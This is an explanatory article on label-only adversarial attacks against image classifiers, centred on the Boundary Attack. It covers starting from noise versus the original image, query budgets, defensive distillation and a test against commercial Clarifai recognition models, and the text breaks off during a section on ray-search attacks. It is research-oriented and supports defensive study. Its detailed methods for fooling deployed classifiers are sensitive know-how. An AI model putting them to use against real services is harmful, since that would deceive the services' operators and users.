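# Boundary attacks on image classifiers, and whether to start from random noise or from the unmodified image

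## What an attacker can learn from a classifier's answers

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "tiger cat" or "bus". According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two research groups independently worked out in 2013 how to compute small changes to an input that make a neural network mislabel it. In pictures, these changes can be too slight for a person to see. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the procedure for finding it an adversarial attack.

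A boundary attack is an adversarial attack in which the attacker sends images to the classifier and sees only the label it returns. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) introduced the original Boundary Attack, which starts from an image the classifier already gets wrong, often random noise, and moves it step by step towards the unmodified image. Nearly every earlier attack started from the unmodified image and moved away from it. Which starting point makes sense depends largely on what the attacker can learn from each answer.

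### Images, distances and boundaries

A classifier receives an image as a list of $d$ numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for models trained on the ImageNet photo collection, has three colour values per pixel, so $d$ = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. For images from CIFAR-10, another standard test set, $d$ = 3,072. Files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but researchers usually rescale to the range 0 to 1, and the distances below are on that scale.

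The classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. An attacker starts with an original image $x$ that the classifier gets right and looks for an adversarial perturbation, a list of $d$ small numbers to add to $x$, that changes the label. Any wrong label will do in an untargeted attack, while in a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. The adversarial region is the set of all inputs that meet the attacker's goal, which can include correctly labelled images. For example, if the target label is "Dalmatian", the region includes ordinary photographs of Dalmatians that the classifier labels correctly. The decision boundary is the surface separating the adversarial region from all other inputs.

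Most papers use one of two distances. The $\ell_2$ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value. The two can rank changes in opposite orders. Raising all 150,528 values by 1/255 gives an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.004 and an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.5, while changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives a distance of 1 on both measures. Many attacks may only use inputs within a fixed distance of the original, often written $\varepsilon$. These inputs form the allowed ball, which is a box under $\ell_\infty$.

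An image with two pixel values is enough to see all of this at once. Suppose a classifier computes

$$S = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 4$$

and returns "cat" when $S$ is negative and "dog" when it is positive. The original image is (0.4, 0.4), which gives $S$ = −1.2, a cat. The attacker wants anything else. The adversarial region is the side of the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 4$ where the classifier returns "dog", and the line itself is the decision boundary. In $\ell_2$ terms the boundary comes closest at (0.544, 0.592), a distance of 0.24. In $\ell_\infty$ terms it comes closest at about (0.571, 0.571), with each value raised by 0.171. An attacker who may change each value by at most 0.1 cannot succeed at all, however clever the method.

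Real classifiers have many labels and curved boundaries, but the same approach applies. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) defines $S$ for an untargeted attack as the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the original label. The attack succeeds exactly when $S$ is above zero, and the boundary is where $S$ equals zero.

### What one query returns

A query is one input sent to the model and the answer received. Attacks differ in how much of the arithmetic that answer exposes.

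| Kind of access | What one query returns | For the image (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Everything the model computes, plus the slope of its loss or score with respect to each of the $d$ input values | $S$ = −1.2, slopes 3 and 4 |
| Scores | A number for every label, or for the top few | $S$ = −1.2 |
| Labels only | The top label | "cat" |
| Surrogate model only | Nothing from the model under attack | The slopes of some other formula, with luck close to 3 and 4 |

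Gradient-based attacks, also known as white-box attacks, need full access to the model. The gradient is the list of slopes in the table's first row, and it shows which way to move each value. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, takes a single step that moves every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its slope. In the two-pixel example, a step slightly larger than 0.171 changes the classifier's answer from cat to dog.

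Score-based attacks don't have access to the slopes but can estimate them from the scores. If raising $x_1$ by 0.01 moves $S$ from −1.2 to −1.17, the slope is 3. Measuring the slope for each value separately would take more than 150,000 queries for a single gradient of an ImageNet image. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead add random noise to all the values at once, measure how the score changes, and average over several trials. In practice the scores may be incomplete. When they wrote, Google's Cloud Vision service returned scores for only some of the top labels, and those scores did not add up to one. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, survey 164 attacks and treat feedback limited to the top few labels as a separate category.

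With labels only, the same nudge is useless. The classifier returns "cat" at (0.40, 0.4), at (0.41, 0.4), and at every other input within 0.24 of the original. An ImageNet classifier has a thousand labels to choose from, but its answer gives the attacker only one useful bit, which is whether the input is in the adversarial region. Small nudges become informative only close to the boundary, where some of them flip the label and others don't. Label-only attacks are also called "decision-based" or "hard-label" attacks. Ilyas and colleagues use "label-only" a little more loosely, to include services that return a ranked list of labels without scores, as photo-tagging apps may do.

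Transfer attacks avoid the problem by using a surrogate model, which the attacker trains or downloads. The attacker computes gradients on the surrogate and sends the finished image to the target in the hope that it fools both. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) notes that making the image this way requires no interaction with the target. However, success depends on how closely the surrogate's boundaries resemble the target's. Many recent attacks are hybrids that use a surrogate to suggest directions and query the target to check them. Brendel and colleagues treat transfer attacks as separate from decision-based ones, while Chen and colleagues count them as a kind of decision-based attack.

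Results from Ilyas and colleagues give a rough idea of how many more queries an attacker needs when the classifier returns less information. They attacked one ImageNet network under three levels of feedback, each time with a randomly chosen target label and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. With all the probabilities, the median attack took 11,550 queries and 99.2% succeeded. With only the top label and its probability, the median rose to 49,624 and success fell to 93.6%. With the top label alone, the attack took about 2.7 million queries and 90% succeeded, on 100 images instead of 1,000. These figures are for particular 2018 algorithms, and newer label-only attacks need far fewer queries. The attacks also differed in starting point as well as feedback. The one with all the probabilities began at the original image, and the other two began at a picture of the target class.

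Richer feedback does not guarantee a better attack in practice. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack, a strong score-based method, to a setting where the attacker sees only the top label's score. It clearly beat the earlier method of Ilyas and colleagues for that setting but fell short of SignFlip, which uses no scores. An attacker who sees the score could ignore it and run SignFlip, so a lack of information can't explain the gap. The gap probably exists because attacks that use partial scores have received less research. The survey found only one published attack designed for the scores of the top few labels, against dozens for labels alone.

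### Measuring efficiency

Researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency in queries because queries cost money. At the price Ilyas and colleagues quoted for one commercial image-moderation service, a million queries came to $2,400. Researchers therefore set a query budget, which *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines as the maximum number of queries per input, after which the attack counts as a failure. Ilyas and colleagues allowed up to a million queries for their score-based attack, and Chen and colleagues stopped at 25,000. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are interested in what an attacker can do with fewer than 100.

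One common measure of an attack is how far its image is from the original after a fixed number of queries. This suits an attack that starts from a misclassified image and uses its queries to move that image closer to the original. When Chen and colleagues ran their untargeted $\ell_2$ attack on 100 ImageNet images, the median distance was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. If the change is spread evenly over the image, a distance of 9.75 changes each colour value by about 6 steps out of 255, and a distance of 0.84 changes it by about half a step.

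The other measure is the success rate, the share of images for which the attack gets within a fixed distance before it runs out of queries. This suits attacks that stay within that distance throughout, since they have no shrinking distance to report. The success rate depends heavily on the limit the experimenter chooses. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses an $\ell_2$ limit of $\sqrt{0.001 \times d}$. For a 224 by 224 colour image that is 12.3, or about 8 steps out of 255 per value, so in the run by Chen and colleagues the median image would already have been within the limit after 1,000 queries.

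Mean distance and success rate usually agree on which attack is better, but not always. Xu and colleagues compared their attack, PARS-OPT, with the older Prior-OPT on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Both attacks used the same two surrogate models. After 4,000 queries, PARS-OPT had the smaller mean distance (12.25 against 12.66) but a slightly lower success rate (65.1% against 65.6%). The gaps are tiny, and by 10,000 queries PARS-OPT did better on both measures. Still, the 4,000-query results illustrate how an attack can reduce its mean distance by getting closer on difficult images that remain outside the distance limit.

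Distances from different papers are not directly comparable because they are not in the same units. Xu and colleagues report a mean, which a few hard-to-attack images can raise, while Chen and colleagues report a median. Brendel and colleagues report the median of the squared $\ell_2$ distance divided by $d$, so their score of 0.0000001 corresponds to an $\ell_2$ distance of roughly 0.12 on a 224 by 224 colour image.

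### Three places to start

An attack that works by repeated improvement needs a first image to improve, and there are three common choices.

An attack with a zero start begins from the unmodified image, so its first perturbation is all zeros. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021), a paper on attacking image search, uses a zero start in the gradient-based version of its attack. Suya and colleagues describe it as the normal choice for attacks that estimate gradients with access to a full set of scores.

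An adversarial start is any input already in the adversarial region, however far from the original. For untargeted attacks, Brendel and colleagues draw each pixel value at random between 0 and 255 and discard the result if the classifier returns the original label. For targeted attacks, they use an image that the classifier already assigns to the target class. Chen and colleagues start untargeted attacks by mixing the original with random noise and increasing the share of noise until the label changes.

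An in-ball random start is the original image plus a small random perturbation that stays within the allowed ball. It doesn't have to be misclassified, and usually it isn't. In the two-pixel example, with a limit of 0.2 per value, only about one in a hundred random points inside the ball is classified as "dog".

Researchers use "random start" and "random initialisation" for both adversarial and in-ball starts. An adversarial start must already have a label the attacker wants but may be at any distance from the clean image, whereas an in-ball start must be close to it and may have any label. In work on gradient-based attacks, "random start" normally means a random point inside the ball. Liu and colleagues, writing about label-only attacks, use "conventional random starts" for noise or unrelated images that lie far outside it. Their "random strategies" even include a perturbation direction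 whose entries are all 1, which involves no randomness. Descriptions of single attacks can also mislead. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, explains that HopSkipJumpAttack adds random noise to the clean image until the label changes. This is an adversarial start, although it sounds like an in-ball one, because the noise has no size limit.

Random points inside the ball can also be used as candidates for the final answer instead of as starting points. For each candidate, one of the search methods in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* draws every entry of the perturbation at random between −$\varepsilon$ and +$\varepsilon$, and no later step builds on that draw.

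The random noise used to start a gradient-based attack is much smaller than the noise used to start a boundary attack. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, a random point inside the ball around a 224 by 224 colour image typically lies at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 7 from the original. Brendel and colleagues show an untargeted boundary attack whose first image has a mean squared error of 0.14, which is a distance of about 145 for an image of that size. A finding that "random initialisation" helps a gradient-based attack is therefore about the smaller noise, and it gives an attacker who sees only labels very little evidence about the larger noise.

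## How the Boundary Attack works

Brendel and colleagues posted the Boundary Attack in December 2017 and presented it in 2018 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Attackers who saw only a model's labels already had a few methods, but Brendel and colleagues judged that none worked well against deep networks trained on natural photographs. Several, published between 2004 and 2012, applied only to linear classifiers or to "convex-inducing" ones, where the region for one of the two answers has no dents or holes. In 2017 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues queried a target model for the labels of synthetic images, trained a surrogate on them and attacked the surrogate. This worked on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which pictures with the same label look much alike, but nobody had shown that it scaled to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. A 2013 method by Battista Biggio and colleagues also trained a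 surrogate on the target's labels, but it required knowledge of the data behind the target model. The crudest method was to move the original image in a random direction until its label changed, but the resulting change was plainly visible and orders of magnitude larger than those made by other attacks.

The Boundary Attack starts with a large perturbation that already fools the classifier, then shrinks it. Brendel and colleagues write that this "inverts the logic of essentially all previous adversarial attacks". In a conventional attack, the image doesn't fool the classifier until the end, and the attacker uses gradients or scores to track progress. In the Boundary Attack, each query tests whether an image slightly closer to the original still fools the classifier. The attacker can stop at any time and keep a working adversarial image.

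The inversion was new to research on adversarial examples, but watermarking researchers had used it earlier. A watermark detector is a two-class classifier, so removing a watermark by querying the detector is the same problem as a label-only attack. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2021) trace such attacks back to 1997 and find that they already used most of the modern techniques, including a binary search for the boundary. *SurFree* also notes that the attack in the last watermarking paper on the subject moved in random directions, much as the Boundary Attack does. *GuidedRay* (2026), a paper on targeted attacks, still credits the Boundary Attack with introducing the label-only setting, which is fair for image classifiers but overlooks the earlier work on watermarking.

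### One step of the attack

From its starting image, which is far from the original because labels give no guidance close to it, the attack takes a random walk along the decision boundary. Let $x$ be the original image, $x_k$ the adversarial image after $k$ steps, and $D_k$ the $\ell_2$ distance between them. Brendel and colleagues want each step $\eta$ to satisfy two conditions:

$$\lVert \eta \rVert_2 = \delta D_k \qquad\qquad D_k - \lVert x_k + \eta - x \rVert_2 = \varepsilon D_k$$

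The number $\delta$ sets the length of the step, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much closer the step brings the image to the original, both as fractions of the current distance. Every value in the new image must also be between 0 and 255. This $\varepsilon$ is not the radius of the allowed ball, which uses the same letter. The paper's pseudocode writes the distance as a squared norm, but the conditions on $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ make sense only with the unsquared distance.

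Drawing at random from all the steps that meet these conditions exactly is difficult, so the authors use an approximation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, writes out each part of it as a formula. With $\delta$ as a share of the distance, the parts are:

1. Draw a list $g$ of $d$ random numbers from a normal distribution, scale it to length $\delta D_k$ and add it to the current image: $a = x_k + \delta D_k \, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$.
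2. Pull the result back onto the sphere of radius $D_k$ around the original: $s = x + D_k \, (a - x) / \lVert a - x \rVert_2$. This is the sideways step, since $s$ is exactly as far from the original as $x_k$ was.
3. Move a small way towards the original: $c = x + (1 - \varepsilon)(s - x)$.
4. Send $c$ to the classifier. If it is still in the adversarial region, it becomes $x_{k+1}$. If not, the attack discards it and $x_{k+1} = x_k$.

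Any value that leaves the valid range goes back to the nearest limit, so the distances are slightly off near black and white pixels.

The two-pixel classifier from the previous section is simple enough that one step can be worked out by hand. It returns "dog" where $S = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 4$ is positive, and the original is the cat at (0.4, 0.4). Suppose the attack has reached (0.82, 0.40), which is a dog with $S$ = 0.06 at a distance of 0.42. Let $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ both be 0.1, which is larger than usual, to make the movement easier to see. If the random draw is (0.5, 1.2), scaling it to a length of $\delta$ times the distance, or 0.042, gives (0.016, 0.039). Adding this to the current point gives (0.836, 0.439), which is 0.438 from the original. Pulling it back to a distance of 0.42 gives (0.818, 0.437), where $S$ = 0.20. Moving a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way toward the original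 then gives (0.777, 0.433), where $S$ = 0.06. The classifier still returns "dog", so the attack keeps the point, and the distance has fallen from 0.42 to 0.378.

If the draw had been (0.5, −1.2), the sideways step would have ended at (0.818, 0.363), where $S$ = −0.09. The classifier would have returned "cat", so the attack would have stayed where it was and drawn again. The attacker doesn't see $S$ in either case.

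In 150,528 dimensions, a random draw is nearly always almost perpendicular to the line to the original image, so the second operation changes it little. In two dimensions, the draw could easily point towards the original or away from it.

The procedure can use any definition of "adversarial", as long as the attacker can check whether an input meets it and can find one input that does. Brendel and colleagues mention other possible goals, such as pushing the correct label out of the classifier's top few predictions or making a speech recogniser reach a certain word error rate.

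### Why about half of the sideways steps should succeed

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. This idea comes from trust-region methods, in which an optimiser steps only as far as its simple approximation of a function is accurate. The attack's approximation is that the decision boundary is flat near the current image. To check this, it first queries the sideways point $s$ on its own. Brendel and colleagues expect around 50% of these points to stay adversarial if the boundary is roughly flat on the scale of the step. The attack reduces $\delta$ when the share is much lower and increases it when the share is close to 50% or higher.

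The 50% success rate comes from symmetry. Suppose the current image sits exactly on a flat boundary. For every small sideways move that lands in the adversarial region, the opposite move lands outside it. The normal distribution produces both with equal probability, so half of the draws succeed.

The step still has to be small even if the boundary is perfectly flat, and Maho and colleagues work out how small. The boundary's lean is the angle between the line from the original to the current image and the direction in which the boundary faces. The lean is zero when the current image is already the closest adversarial image, and it is 53 degrees in the two-pixel example. In the flat slice that contains the original, the current image and the sideways direction, the sphere is a circle. This circle crosses the boundary at the current image and again further round, at an angle of twice the lean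 from the current image. A sideways step stays adversarial only if it goes the right way and stops before the second crossing.

A sideways step has plenty of room to stay adversarial in a two-pixel image but very little in an image with 150,528 values, because a random slice captures only a small part of the boundary's lean. If the boundary leans by 45 degrees overall, it leans by about 0.15 degrees within a typical random slice. A sideways step with $\delta$ = 0.01 turns through 0.57 degrees, so it usually overshoots, and only about 3% of such steps stay adversarial. With $\delta$ = 0.001, about 42% do.

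When the image is on a flat boundary, at most half of the orthogonal steps stay adversarial, and very short steps always reach that share. A share near half means that the steps could be longer, so the rule increases the step size $\delta$. A share well below half means that the boundary bends or that the steps overshoot, and shorter steps help with both. A share well above half usually means that the image is still some way inside the adversarial region, as it is at the start.

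Brendel and colleagues adjust the inward step size $\varepsilon$ separately, by tracking how often the whole step succeeds, sideways and inward together. They give 25% as an example of a threshold. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* puts the target for the inward step at roughly 50%. The two figures agree if the 50% counts only candidates whose sideways step succeeded, since about half of sideways steps do. As the image nears the closest point it can reach, $\varepsilon$ has to shrink for any step to succeed, and the attack has converged when $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

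Foolbox, a library of attacks that includes the authors' own code, starts both step sizes at 0.01 and adjusts them by multiplying or dividing by 1.5. The attack stops when the inward step size falls below 0.0000001 or after 25,000 steps. Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* page describes an older version with a default of 5,000 iterations. Each iteration could try up to 25 random directions and so use many queries, which means iteration counts from one version are not comparable with query counts from another.

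### One run from noise to a near-copy

Brendel and colleagues published the intermediate images of an untargeted run. The table gives the mean squared error, which is the squared $\ell_2$ distance divided by $d$, and the corresponding typical change per colour value on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Queries so far | Mean squared error | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 95 |
| 80 | 0.056 | 60 |
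| 1,053 | 0.0080 | 23 |
| 1,828 | 0.00056 | 6.0 |
| 4,513 | 0.00011 | 2.7 |
| 8,272 | 0.000044 | 1.7 |
| 42,213 | 0.0000061 | 0.6 |
| 200,667 | 0.0000012 | 0.3 |

The attack cut the distance about 36-fold in its first 4,513 queries, then needed another 196,000 queries to cut it roughly tenfold more. Early progress was uneven. The error barely moved between 454 and 711 queries, from 0.018 to 0.017, but fell 14-fold between 1,053 and 1,828.

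The slow finish is expected from the geometry. If the boundary leans by 45 degrees, the best point in a typical random slice is only about 3 parts per million closer to the original than the current image is. Over the last 158,000 queries of the run, the distance fell by an average of about 5 parts per million per query. The match is only rough, since a real boundary is not flat and its lean changes along the way, but it suggests that the attack was doing about as well as random directions allow.

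A targeted run started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After around 10,000 queries, the image clearly looked like a cat to humans, with no trace of the dog, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian. The run continued to 416,094 queries.

### How it compared with gradient-based attacks in 2017

The original paper's results are now of historical interest, since the networks and rival attacks date from 2017 or earlier. They mattered because Brendel and colleagues compared an attack that used only labels with three that had full access to the model. The first was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), for which they searched for the smallest step that worked. The second, DeepFool, repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. The third, the Carlini & Wagner attack, uses a gradient-based optimiser to look for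 a small perturbation that changes the label, and they ran it with its default settings.

The evaluation used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 250 from ImageNet for each of three networks. The scores below are medians of the mean squared error for untargeted attacks, so lower is better.

| Attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (×10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (×10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3 (×10⁻⁷) |
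|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini & Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The Boundary Attack had the best score on CIFAR-10 and came second everywhere else, behind Carlini & Wagner on MNIST and DeepFool on the three ImageNet networks. In targeted attacks it scored worse than Carlini & Wagner on all three networks tested, by 10% on CIFAR-10, 35% on MNIST and 74% on VGG-19. Brendel and colleagues later said that their median perturbation was always within a factor of two of the best attack's. The scores are squared distances, so the gap in ordinary distance is smaller, at most about 30%.

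On ImageNet, a score of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a typical change of 0.08 on the scale of 0 to 255, but an ordinary image file stores only whole numbers. An attacker could save a perturbation of that size only by concentrating it, for example by changing about 1,000 of the 150,528 values by one step each. The differences at the bottom of the table therefore reflect how precisely each method can locate the boundary more than what an attacker could put into a file.

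The Boundary Attack took a very large amount of computation. This was measured by how many times each attack ran the ResNet-50 network forwards, to get a prediction, and backwards, to get a gradient, averaged over 20 images.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | about 7 | about 37 |
| Carlini & Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 |

DeepFool found smaller perturbations on this network with 44 passes. At the price Ilyas and colleagues quoted, 1.2 million queries would cost about $2,900 for one image. The Boundary Attack paper notes that an attacker who only wants the change to be invisible needs far fewer queries, and the published run supports this. Even so, a run with Foolbox's current default of 25,000 steps stops long before the point where the paper measured its results.

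Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, tested the attack under a tighter query budget on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target label. They counted a success when the $\ell_2$ distance fell below 25.89, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 13 out of 255 on their larger images. The Boundary Attack succeeded on 3% of the images within 1,000 queries, 17% within 5,000 and 33% within 15,000. These rates were low, but the other existing methods they tested did worse. Within 15,000 queries, a transfer attack succeeded on 9% of the images and the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues on none.

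Liu and colleagues attribute the attack's low efficiency to its blind search. The attack draws each new direction at random, and a failed query affects only the step sizes, so the attack never estimates the boundary's orientation. Brendel and colleagues suggested improving the attack by learning better proposals for a given model, or by basing each proposal on recent successes and failures. Most of the faster attacks that followed use their queries to choose better directions.

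### Hidden gradients and a commercial service

Brendel and colleagues also argued that label-only attacks are useful for testing defences. Some defences make a model look robust by making its gradients useless to an attacker, but barely move the decision boundary away from the images. Researchers call this gradient masking, and defensive distillation was a well-known example in 2017.

Defensive distillation relies on the softmax, the formula that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. The defender trains a network with its raw scores divided by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax is applied. The defender then trains a second network of the same design on the first one's probabilities, again dividing by $T$, and uses this second network with $T$ = 1. Because the second network learned to produce scores that suit division by $T$, its scores are now about $T$ times too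 large for the formula. Suppose $T$ was 10 and two labels have scores of 40 and 20. The top label would get a probability of 88% during training, but it gets more than 99.9999% in use. With the probabilities almost exactly 0 and 1, small changes to the image hardly affect them, and the gradient of the loss is almost zero.

The success rate of gradient-based attacks at first fell from close to 100% to 0.5%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then showed that using the gradients of the raw scores brought it back to almost 100%. The Boundary Attack doesn't need this change, because dividing every score by the same number never changes which label scores highest.

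Brendel and colleagues confirmed this on distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where FGSM failed completely. The Boundary Attack's median score rose from 0.0036 on the ordinary network to 0.0042 on the distilled one for MNIST, and from 0.0000056 to 0.000013 for CIFAR-10. They call the perturbation sizes "fairly similar" and conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. That description fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10, where the distance grew by about half. Even so, the larger CIFAR-10 perturbation is still tiny, whereas FGSM's failure had suggested a far more robust model.

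The last test of the Boundary Attack was on two models run by Clarifai, which sells image recognition as an online service. One recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai also returned confidence scores, but the attack received only the top name. Photographs were cropped to 100 by 100 pixels and checked to make sure Clarifai identified each one correctly. The attack succeeded if Clarifai then gave any other answer, or none.

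The paper shows five examples for each of two Clarifai models, one that identifies brands and one that identifies celebrities. The logos were from SAP, UPS, Mercedes, Shell and Samsung. After the attack, the brand model found no logo in four of the images and reported Warner Brothers in the fifth. The celebrity model gave the wrong name for all five portraits. Clarifai's models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. A few perturbations, including those for Shell and SAP, were about as small as on ImageNet, but most had a mean squared error between 0.001 and 0.01, a typical change of 8 to 25 steps out of 255 per value. Some of the altered images had slightly noticeable noise, but the paper describes most as close to indistinguishable from the originals.

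## Why label-only attacks leave the original image, and why noise will do

The Boundary Attack could not start from the original image even if an attacker wanted it to. The length of every step is a fraction $\delta$ of the current distance to the original, and at the original that distance is zero, so the attack would never move. An attacker could fix the step length by hand, but the attack would still have nothing to follow. The argument that leads from there to a sheet of random noise has five steps:

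1. The attacker sees only the label.
2. The label is the same everywhere close to a correctly classified image, so small changes reveal nothing. This is flat feedback.
3. A search that moves by small steps needs a place where small steps change the answer, and that place is the decision boundary.
4. A boundary search, which repeatedly halves the line between the original and any adversarial input, ends at such a place.
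5. For an untargeted attack, uniform random noise is a cheap adversarial input.

Label-only attacks leave the original image mainly because feedback there is flat, meaning that small changes to the image usually don't change the label. Xu and colleagues give this as the main reason that label-only attacks are hard. The attack doesn't have to start from noise, since other starting images also work and an attacker with extra information can choose a better one.

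### A loss that stays infinite

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, make the case with a loss function, a number that the attack tries to reduce. For a candidate image $x'$ and an original $x$, their loss is

$$L(x') = \lVert x' - x \rVert_2 + \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x' \text{ is adversarial} \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

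The attack by Dong and colleagues adds a random vector to the current image and keeps the result only if the loss goes down. The original image has infinite loss because it is not adversarial. Almost all candidates near it also have infinite loss, so the attack discards them. Dong and colleagues argue that deep networks generally withstand random noise, so a random vector will rarely produce an adversarial image and the loss would stay infinite.

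If the attack starts from an adversarial image, the loss is the distance to the original, and every image the attack accepts is adversarial and closer than the last. For a dodging attack, where the model should fail to recognise the person, Dong and colleagues start from a random vector. For an impersonation attack, where the model should recognise a specific other person, they start from a picture of that person.

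A vector could still happen to give a finite loss, and the attack could continue from there as usual. Whether waiting for one is practical depends on how rare such vectors are.

### How flat the feedback is

Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance $r$ from the original. The attacker adds a random change of length $t$, and only the part of it that points straight at the boundary counts. In $d$ dimensions that part is about $tz/\sqrt{d}$, where $z$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The label changes when this is larger than $r$, which means when

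$$z > \frac{r\sqrt{d}}{t}.$$

The Boundary Attack's median score on the ResNet-50 network, $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.123. For a 224 by 224 colour image, $\sqrt{d}$ is 388, so $r\sqrt{d}$ is about 48. The formula then gives these chances:

| Length of the random change | Typical change per value, out of 255 | Chance that the label changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | effectively zero |
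| 7 | 5 | 1 in 200 billion |
| 12 | 8 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 24 | 16 | 1 in 42 |
| 48 | 32 | 1 in 6 |

A random point in the $\ell_\infty$ ball of 8/255 typically has a length of 7. An attacker who sent random points from that ball would expect to need billions of queries to find an adversarial image, even though one exists at a distance of 0.123. This is because a random change almost never points toward the adversarial region. Small pictures are misleading here, because in the two-pixel example, where the boundary is 0.24 away, a random step of length 0.5 crosses it about one time in three.

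These chances are only rough, because they assume a single flat boundary and a real classifier has many curved ones. The conclusion would hold even if the first two rows were wrong by several orders of magnitude.

Counting labels over many noisy copies does not help either. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues queries several noisy versions of an image and uses the share that get the wanted label in place of the missing score. Dong and colleagues say this takes about 25 queries for each estimate and more than 1,000 for each update of the image. The method works when it starts at a picture of the target class, where some of the noisy copies keep the label and others lose it. Around the original image, all 25 copies would get the original label before and after any small change, so the estimated slope would be zero.

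### How close to the boundary is close enough

The same formula applies to an image already in the adversarial region, at a distance $h$ from the boundary. A random change of length $t$ moves it back out of that region when $z$ is larger than $h\sqrt{d}/t$. If the image is exactly on the boundary, $h$ is zero and half of all random changes flip the label, however short they are. Each query then gives close to one bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can hold.

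The useful zone around the boundary is thin, however. With random changes of length 1, an image 0.001 from the boundary loses its adversarial label about 35% of the time. At 0.01 from the boundary, this happens about once in 19,000 tries, so the attacker learns almost as little as at the original image. Chen and colleagues derive a bound with the same ratio and use it to set the precision of the boundary search in HopSkipJumpAttack. For $\ell_2$ attacks, they stop when the remaining gap is $d^{-3/2}$ of the line between the two images. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that is one part in 58 million, which takes only 26 halvings, and so 26 queries.

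Those 26 queries are enough to search from any adversarial input, however far it is from the original. The line between the two images has one adversarial end and one that is not, so the label must change somewhere along it, and repeated halving will find such a point. If the line crosses the boundary more than once, the search may not find the crossing nearest the original, but the attack can start from any of them.

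The Boundary Attack, as Brendel and colleagues describe it, has no boundary search. It moves from the noise toward the original image by its ordinary steps. In the run they published, the distance to the original fell from about 145 to about 52 over the first 454 queries. A boundary search could probably have achieved much of that reduction in a couple of dozen queries.

### Leaving the original without noise

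The target's label stays the same near the original image, so it can't show an attack which direction to move, but that information can come from elsewhere. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, take their first direction from a surrogate model. They compute the surrogate's gradient at the original image and keep only the signs, giving a pattern of +1 or −1 for every colour value. At full strength, the pattern would replace the picture entirely, so a boundary search on the target model reduces its strength until the label is about to change back. The attack continues with surrogate gradients and switches to estimates from the target's labels when the surrogate's directions stop helping.

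Park and colleagues compared their attack with four others, including the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack, and report success rates about five times higher, especially with budgets of 100 and 250 queries. This is good evidence against random starts when a decent surrogate model is available. The attack takes its first direction from the surrogate, whose gradients the attacker can see, and the target model's labels begin to matter only at the boundary, as in any other label-only attack. The result is therefore not evidence that the target's labels can guide an attacker near the original image.

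*Copy and Paste* (2019), a paper on choosing starting images, describes a trade-off. It says that stepping from the original image towards the adversarial region is "considered very hard". Attackers usually estimate gradients or take them from a surrogate model, which can be unreliable and use many queries before finding the region. Starting from an image that already has the wanted label makes the attack reliable, but that image is far from the original, so the attack needs many steps to get close to it.

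A second way out is to take long steps instead of short ones. Ray-search attacks keep the original image as a fixed centre and ask how far one must go in a given direction before the label changes. Xu and colleagues write this boundary distance as

$$f(\theta) = \inf \left\{ \lambda > 0 : x + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\lVert \theta \rVert} \text{ is adversarial} \right\}.$$

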